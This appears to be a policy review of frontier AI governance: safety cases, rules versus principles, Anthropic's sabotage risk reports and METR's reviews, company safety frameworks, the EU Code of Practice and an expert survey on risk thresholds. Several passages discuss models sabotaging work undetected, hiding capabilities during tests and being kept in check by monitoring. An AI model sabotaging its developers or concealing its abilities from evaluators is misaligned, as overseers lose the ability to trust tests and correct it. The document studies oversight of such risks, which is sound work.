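Safety cases suit a regulator that sets an outcome and leaves the means to the developer. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, consider when regulators should do this. A rule, such as "do not drive faster than 70 miles per hour", prescribes or prohibits specific behaviour. A principle, such as "drive at a reasonable speed", leaves people to work out what it requires. For frontier AI, a rule might demand a particular test before release, while a principle might say only that systems should be "safe and secure". Many requirements fall in between, and the same law can be specific about one matter and general about another.

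Schuett and colleagues argue that regulators should write detailed rules only when they understand the risk well and know which behaviour would reduce it. A strong need for legal certainty usually favours rules. If companies' interests conflict with the public's, regulators need either rules or close supervision. Who should fill in the details (legislators, regulators or standards bodies) depends on who has the expertise, who can update the text quickly and whose interests match the purpose of the law.

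Schuett and colleagues applied these tests to nine safety practices listed by the UK government and concluded that most requirements should stay fairly abstract for now. Reporting is an exception, because regulators can already specify the kinds of information developers must provide.

Schuett and colleagues recommend that lawmakers begin with principles, have regulators and third parties supervise developers closely, and urgently build up regulators' expertise. Some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices. As best practices emerge, more of the requirements should become rules. The researchers would favour more rules from the start if adequate safety measures already existed and outsiders were as able as developers to improve them.

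US nuclear regulation moved the other way. It began with detailed rules and became more principle-based from the 1990s, because the rules had not prevented accidents such as Three Mile Island and were considered too burdensome. Schuett and colleagues point out that early nuclear regulators knew more than the industry, because the US military had developed the technology. AI regulators know less than the companies, which makes it hard for them to write good rules and may also make it hard for them to recognise a bad safety case. Schuett and colleagues reply that judging a safety practice is much easier than specifying one, and their proposal depends on this.

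Buhl and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by comparing safety cases with specific rules. The main advantage of safety cases is that developers, who know most about their systems, have to work out which safeguards are enough. Safety cases often cost developers more than rules do, but only a handful of well-funded companies would have to pay for them. Reviewing each safety case takes regulators a lot of work, though writing rules and keeping them up to date is expensive too.

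Companies can game either system. They can exploit a loophole in a rule, as Volkswagen did with diesel emissions, and they may get a weak safety case past a reviewer who has to rely on judgement. Regulatory capture, where a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, is also possible under both. Lobbyists can influence how rules are written, and a reviewer with wide discretion can do a company favours that outsiders may not notice, especially if the safety case is partly secret. Regulators could reduce this danger by explaining their decisions or accepting outside audits.

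Buhl and colleagues favour safety cases for the most advanced systems. They suggest that regulators could then turn the best practices they see into rules for later systems of similar capability. This division is sensible because by then regulators will have seen several attempts to manage the same danger.

### Objections to safety cases

Buhl and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that safety cases can create false assurance, citing, among others, Nancy Leveson, whose work led to STPA. People who set out to show that a system is safe may overlook reasons to think it is not. Buhl and colleagues reply that an explicit argument makes gaps easier to find, and that a third party could write an opposing "risk case".

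Both remedies depend on a capable reviewer. Buhl and colleagues conclude from other industries that, without capable review, errors and confirmation bias can seriously affect safety cases. Their sources include the independent review into the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006. Buhl and colleagues therefore warn decision-makers not to rely too heavily on safety cases until reviewers have enough expertise. New review bodies could begin by giving advice, and may have to offer unusually high salaries to attract staff from industry.

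There is also little empirical evidence that safety cases work. Buhl and colleagues concede this, citing a 2021 paper by Ibrahim Habli and others, but reply that such evidence is hard to produce and that most practitioners consider safety cases effective. The practitioners' opinion is weak evidence, since few of them will see the rare accident that would prove a safety case wrong.

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and a colleague, who work in safety engineering and law, argue that AI researchers use the term "safety case" but have adopted little of the method. In aerospace, they explain, a safety argument covers engineering decisions throughout development, and testing is only one part of it. AI safety cases tend to come after development and rely on the developer's failure to find problems. They fear that this could lead to "paper safety", documents that merely rubber-stamp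 a decision. If AI developers adopt none of the practices behind safety cases, their use in other industries is no reason to use them for AI.

This criticism applies only partly to Buhl and colleagues, who want developers to begin the safety case during development, though their sketch still relies mainly on tests of the model's capabilities. Feakins and colleagues also object to using risk cases alongside safety cases, because the UK Ministry of Defence rejected the method and the method's designers meant it to replace safety cases. The Ministry's rejection is a good reason to find out what went wrong, but having someone independent challenge the developer's argument still seems useful.

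Feakins and colleagues also report a different worry from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case involves collecting evidence from the start of development.

Their own proposals also have a gap in how they handle extinction risk. They note that even a negligible chance of human extinction seems to make the severity of a risk infinite, and suggest reducing such a risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). But ALARP lets a developer stop adding safeguards only when the cost of adding more is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, and no cost is grossly disproportionate to avoiding an infinite loss. A numerical limit on probability, like the one in the sketch, at least gives the developer a point to stop.

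### Anthropic's risk reports and their reviewers

In October 2025 Anthropic published a trial version of a document much like a safety case, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, by Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025). They knew of no complete example from another frontier developer. They examined the risk that a model, acting on its own, would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. They focused on Claude Opus 4 and judged this risk "very low, but not completely negligible". They were moderately confident that the model had no consistent dangerous goals and could not reliably carry out complex sabotage undetected. They did not think this was enough, so they also assessed the most likely routes to sabotage one by one.

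An internal Anthropic team and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, each reviewed the report. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on unredacted drafts. Both reviewers accepted the risk rating but questioned some of the evidence and reasoning. Bowman and colleagues say the exercise led them to revise their account of how sabotage might happen and contributed to changes in how Anthropic trains its models. This is some evidence, though from the company itself, that writing out a safety argument can improve safety work.

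Bowman and colleagues avoid the term "safety case" because they estimate the existing risk without arguing that it is below a level fixed in advance. The first company-wide report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), takes the same approach. It covers all of Anthropic's models, including those used only internally, so it avoids the problem of adding up separate safety cases.

| Danger | Main reasons given | Anthropic's rating |
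|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models | No dangerous coherent goals, in Anthropic's judgement; monitoring and security controls | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research and development | Claude Opus 4.6 is far from able to automate the work fully | Very low |
| Known types of chemical and biological weapons | Filters, user vetting and other safeguards on the strongest model | Very low but not negligible |
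| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Claude Opus 4.6 cannot yet give well-resourced groups meaningful help | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

To manage the risk from known weapons, Anthropic already relies on safeguards for its strongest model, as Buhl and colleagues expected developers would eventually have to. Instead of using a fixed risk limit, it argues that its work passes a "societal cost-benefit test" because staying in business lets it do potentially beneficial things. Outsiders would find this harder to check than a risk limit, and a company is a poor judge of its own value to society.

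METR's later reviews were mixed. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Claude Opus 4.6, METR found the evidence generally clear but wanted more analysis in places. In May, METR (2026) was more critical of the company-wide report's section on automated research. Part of the evidence was a survey about model use with a small sample and coarse questions, in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". The section also overlooked the danger that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it fully. METR found the evidence inadequate but agreed with the "very low" rating for other reasons, including its own tests.

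METR's criticism somewhat supports Schuett and colleagues' view that outsiders can judge safety practices, at least if they have expertise and access to confidential material. It also shows that a correct rating can rest on a poor argument, and a regulator who read only the ratings would miss that.

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic said that incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. The change counts in Anthropic's favour, because a purely bureaucratic exercise would probably not have produced a worse rating. However, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, had not used its power to demand an outside review of the report, according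 to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

The Next Web also reports that Anthropic has changed its threshold for novel weapons. The old threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" people who pose a threat, while the new one covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says its models may give such people significant help but do not meet the new threshold. A model that may have crossed the old threshold is therefore below the new one without having become any safer. In a full safety case, Anthropic would have to show why the new threshold is safe enough.

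## Influence on company frameworks, the EU Code of Practice and policy debates

AI companies were already using capability thresholds when Koessler and colleagues wrote about them. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call it the first framework of its kind. The policy paired levels of model capability with safeguards, and Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, a group of companies promised to publish frameworks with thresholds for severe risks. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, published in June 2024, cites both Anthropic's policy and the Seoul commitments.

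Companies therefore did not get the idea of capability thresholds from that paper. Its contribution was to derive them from a stated limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. If later frameworks contained such limits, the paper may have influenced them, but a citation or a role in the drafting would be much better evidence.

### What three companies commit to

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues found that twelve companies had kept their Seoul promise to publish a framework and six had not. The table compares three of the twelve. Its first row is based on Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The other two rows describe the framework versions listed in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), mostly as Stelling and colleagues report them.

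| Company and version | Capability thresholds | Stated harm and likelihood | Consequence of crossing a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Four, covering known and novel chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research | For novel weapons, harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse; no probability | Planned safeguards and reporting; no unconditional commitment to pause |
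| OpenAI, April 2025 | "High" and "Critical" levels | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage; no probability | Development halts at "Critical" if safeguards are insufficient |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | "Critical Capability Levels" | "Heightened risk of severe harm", undefined; no probability | Possible safeguards; no clear, binding commitment to halt |

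All three companies use capability thresholds, but none states a risk threshold in Koessler and colleagues' sense. OpenAI comes closest because it says how much harm counts as severe. But its definition doesn't set an acceptable probability of such harm, so a company that accepted a 1 in 100 chance each year could adopt it, as could one that accepted 1 in a million.

The numbers that do appear mostly measure progress in AI research. One of OpenAI's thresholds is a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic sets one threshold partly at a doubling of the rate of AI progress. In its example, a normal year of progress multiplies effective computing power by 9 (a factor of 3 from more hardware and another factor of 3 from better algorithms), so two years of progress in one would multiply it by 81. Such thresholds are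 easier to check than a probability of catastrophe, but they don't show how much harm the faster progress would cause.

Another resemblance is the use of safety cases. Collman, Rogero and Brewer report in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework required a governance body to find a safety case adequate before general release of a model that had reached a critical level. Buhl and colleagues had recommended safety cases for release decisions a few months earlier. Google DeepMind could have got the idea from them, from older industries that use safety cases, or from other AI researchers.

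### Anthropic's retreat from a unilateral pause

Anthropic released version 3.0 of its policy on 24 February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). It had previously described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept risk acceptable. Version 3.0 dropped that description.

Anthropic's main argument is that total risk depends on every developer. It says that if one company paused to build safeguards while others carried on, the least careful developers would determine the pace of development, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. For example, security strong enough to stop a state from stealing model weights is now only a recommendation.

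The old policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could weaken them if competitors did not follow, whereas it now starts from weaker ones and adds to them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic has not lowered the safeguards already in place. It also promised regular risk reports and a public list of non-binding safety goals. In version 3.1, it made clear that it remains free to pause even when the policy does not require it.

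Williams and Freund wrote for GovAI, where Koessler is also a research scholar, though GovAI's blog posts give only their authors' views. They disliked the change at first but later changed their minds. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they thought keeping the promise along with the escape clause would tempt the company to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it was not. They still worry that other companies will weaken their commitments without becoming more open, and that Anthropic largely assesses its own work.

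An honest statement of intentions is better than a promise nobody expects the company to keep. But the reason for a risk limit is that a company sets it before commercial pressure arrives, and Anthropic has made pressure from competitors part of its policy. The change shows how much depends on whether the baseline for marginal risk includes competitors' models, a question Koessler and colleagues left open. Under version 3.0 of the policy, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve any risk report that uses a marginal comparison to justify going ahead, which is a useful but internal check.

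### Scoring frameworks against older industries

Siméon Campos and colleagues (2025) adapted established risk management into a full framework for AI developers, covering risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and governance. As Stelling and colleagues summarise it, a company states the most risk it will accept, as a probability and severity of harm, then uses risk modelling to turn that limit into pairs of measurable conditions. If an indicator of danger reaches a set level, an indicator of how well the safeguards work must reach a matching level, or the company pauses.

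This closely resembles the indirect method of Koessler and colleagues, with more attention to the safeguards. Suppose a model would raise attackers' success rate from 1% to 3%, but the company's limit allows a rise of only one percentage point. The safeguards would have to remove at least half of the increase, and the company would have to measure whether they did.

Stelling, Campos and colleagues turned the framework into 65 weighted criteria and scored twelve companies' published policies on each, from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment. The framework's four parts counted equally.

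| Company | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Median of twelve | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best score on every criterion | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

The last row combines the highest score any company achieved on each criterion. It is three times the median, so companies could improve a great deal by copying one another. The combined score is lowest for analysis and evaluation, which includes setting risk limits. No company set a limit that combined a probability with a severity, or described how it would set one. xAI specified only a severity, of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of attack. No company set a measurable standard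 for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum share of attempts to bypass them that may succeed.

The scores measure companies' written commitments, so a company with careful practices but a vague policy scores worse than one that ignores a detailed policy. This partly explains why Meta, at 21%, came out ahead of Google DeepMind, while another assessment, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, which helped write the framework of G42, the company in third place. They published their reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can check for bias. Anthropic's score predates version 3.0 of its policy.

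Collman, Rogero and Brewer criticised five frameworks on similar grounds in a 2025 series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They argue that companies list the dangers they can foresee and treat the rest as negligible. In their view, a proper framework would estimate the chance of failing to anticipate a dangerous capability, of failing to detect it, and of having no adequate safeguard, and then estimate the risk that remains. In the petroleum industry, by contrast, investigators of accidents and near misses deliberately look for risks that nobody had documented.

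Collman and colleagues also point out that a test gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, because a later user may elicit more capability or the model may hide its ability. A company that writes "models that pose severe risks" when it means "models that we assess as posing severe risks" overlooks the possibility that its assessment is wrong. This is a strong argument against capability thresholds that have no margin for error.

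The MIRI writers want companies to publish probabilities, even if these are guesses, so that others can challenge the figures. Koessler and colleagues also want written estimates but would give them limited weight. The MIRI writers expect honest numbers to show that continuing AI development is reckless, since they think superintelligence built with current understanding would most likely end in disaster. Readers can reject that forecast and still agree that companies should show their estimates. Companies have since only partly addressed the criticism. OpenAI has defined severe harm, and Anthropic rates its overall risk in words such as "low".

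### The EU Code of Practice, step by step

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to providers of the most advanced models. The chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, follows the same sequence of steps as ISO 31000.

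| Step in the Code | What the provider has to do | Closest borrowed tool |
|---|---|---|
| Risk scenarios | Describe how each identified risk might come about | Scenario analysis |
| Risk modelling | Map the pathways from the model to harm | Risk models, causal mapping, bow ties |
| Risk estimation | Estimate probability and severity, in words or numbers | Risk matrices, Delphi |
| Risk tiers | Define measurable levels of capability, including at least one the model has not reached | Capability thresholds |
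| Safety margin | Allow for later improvements, weak tests and failing safeguards | Margin for error in a risk limit |
| Acceptance decision | Proceed only if each risk and the overall risk are acceptable | Risk evaluation |
| Model Report | Justify the decision to the EU's AI Office | Safety case |

Every provider has to assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. To assess whether its model could help an amateur make a pathogen, for example, a provider writes scenarios, tests the model, maps the steps to an attack and estimates the risk, perhaps as "unlikely" with "high" impact. It then checks the results against a tier such as "gives amateurs significant help". If the model is just below the tier but users could probably improve it after release, the safety margin may require the provider to treat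 it as having reached the tier. The provider then has to restrict or withhold the model, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

The Code requires providers to estimate risk. Their risk tiers must refer to capabilities but don't have to include risk estimates, which is close to what Koessler and colleagues recommend for now. The Code also allows qualitative risk matrices, despite their flaws.

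Koessler and colleagues wanted regulators to set the limit on acceptable risk, but under the Code each provider chooses and justifies its own criteria. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that fixing the criteria in advance stops providers from adjusting their risk tolerance before a release, which is a little too optimistic because a provider can revise its framework. It must record how and why it did so and give the AI Office the unredacted new version within five business days, so the regulator would at least see a change made to suit a release.

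The Model Report has much in common with a safety case. The provider has to give a detailed justification for accepting the risks, say when that justification would no longer hold, and supply at least five random samples from each relevant test. But unlike a nuclear regulator, the AI Office does not have to give its approval first. It may receive the full report up to 15 business days late if the provider sends an interim version.

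The Code also mixes principles and rules, much as Schuett and colleagues recommended in *From Principles to Rules*. It requires only that safeguards be "appropriate", but it sets exact deadlines for reporting serious incidents: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death.

Koessler's co-author Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote the papers on risk thresholds, safety cases and the choice between rules and principles, is one of nine chairs and vice-chairs listed on the cover of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Koessler is not one of the nine, and the cover gives no evidence of any other role in the drafting. Anderljung's role makes some influence plausible, but it does not show which ideas came from those papers. The drafters could have taken the sequence of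 steps from ISO 31000, as Koessler and Schuett did, and capability tiers from the companies.

### Signatories and enforcement

In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission lists 21 signatories to the whole Code, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. Meta declined to sign, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. Developers that have not signed must still comply with the AI Act, but have to show their compliance in other ways.

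The duties on new models took effect on 2 August 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could begin enforcing them a year later by demanding information, obtaining access to models or ordering recalls. For signatories, the Commission planned to focus on whether they follow the Code, as it stated in *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025).

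Anthropic's signature of the Code of Practice matters more since the company changed its own policy. Anthropic no longer promises in that policy to pause if it cannot keep risk acceptable, but by signing the Code, it agreed to proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. It addresses legal requirements that differ from its policy in separate documents. How much the Code constrains Anthropic depends on whether the AI Office challenges the company's criteria for acceptable risk, which takes expertise. In a joint statement, the Code's chairs and vice-chairs called for the Office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff.

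They also warned that the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ training operations might soon cover hundreds of models, although they had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers. They suggested raising the threshold, letting providers contest it quickly, or taking capabilities into account. This fits Heim and Koessler's view that compute should be only a first filter.

### The OECD survey and consultation

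A project with the OECD is the clearest sign of influence on policy debate. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) invited 379 experts in autumn 2024 to rate 98 statements from -2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and 166 took part.

| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Risk thresholds should inform decisions about deployment | 1.22 |
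| A lack of reliable estimation methods makes risk thresholds hard to set and evaluate | 1.23 |
| Capability thresholds should be based on risk thresholds | 0.54 |
| Exceeding a risk threshold should trigger a strict decision rule | 0.00 |
| AI risk thresholds should be based on those of other safety-critical industries | 0.61 |
| Other industries' risk thresholds may not apply to advanced AI | 0.82 |
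| Governments alone should set thresholds | -0.42 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | -1.43 |

The experts broadly shared Koessler and colleagues' view that risk thresholds should inform decisions without determining them. They were less keen on leaving the limits to governments and preferred panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people (1.08). On average, they mildly agreed with using other industries' thresholds, but also with doubts that those thresholds apply to AI. These answers are compatible if AI regulators treat the thresholds as a starting point to adjust, but the survey offers little support for copying them unchanged.

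Survey respondents in the private sector were less supportive of basing capability thresholds on risk thresholds than other respondents were (an average of -0.08 against 0.70). They also agreed less that the limitations of model tests make capability thresholds hard to set (0.67 against 1.46), which suggests that their lower support doesn't come from knowing better how unreliable the measurements are. Reluctance to take on new duties may be part of the explanation, since they were less keen on telling an independent public body when a model crosses a capability threshold (0.50 against 1.33). The private-sector group was small, at about 25 people if everyone who completed the survey gave their sector.

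In a parallel public consultation with 45 participants, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* was the most recommended resource, with 11 mentions. Heim and Koessler's paper on compute came second with eight, and Sara Hooker's critique of compute thresholds had seven. This is direct evidence that people in the debate were reading Koessler's work, but the group was small, and the question asked for useful publications on AI risk thresholds, so a paper with that title was an obvious answer.

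None of this is independent support for the proposals. Schuett, who led the survey, also co-wrote the paper on risk thresholds. Schuett and colleagues took several of the survey's definitions from that paper and from Heim and Koessler, and they thank Koessler and Anderljung for feedback and support. They acknowledge that the survey never asked directly whether thresholds are appropriate, and that its questions may have suggested that they are.
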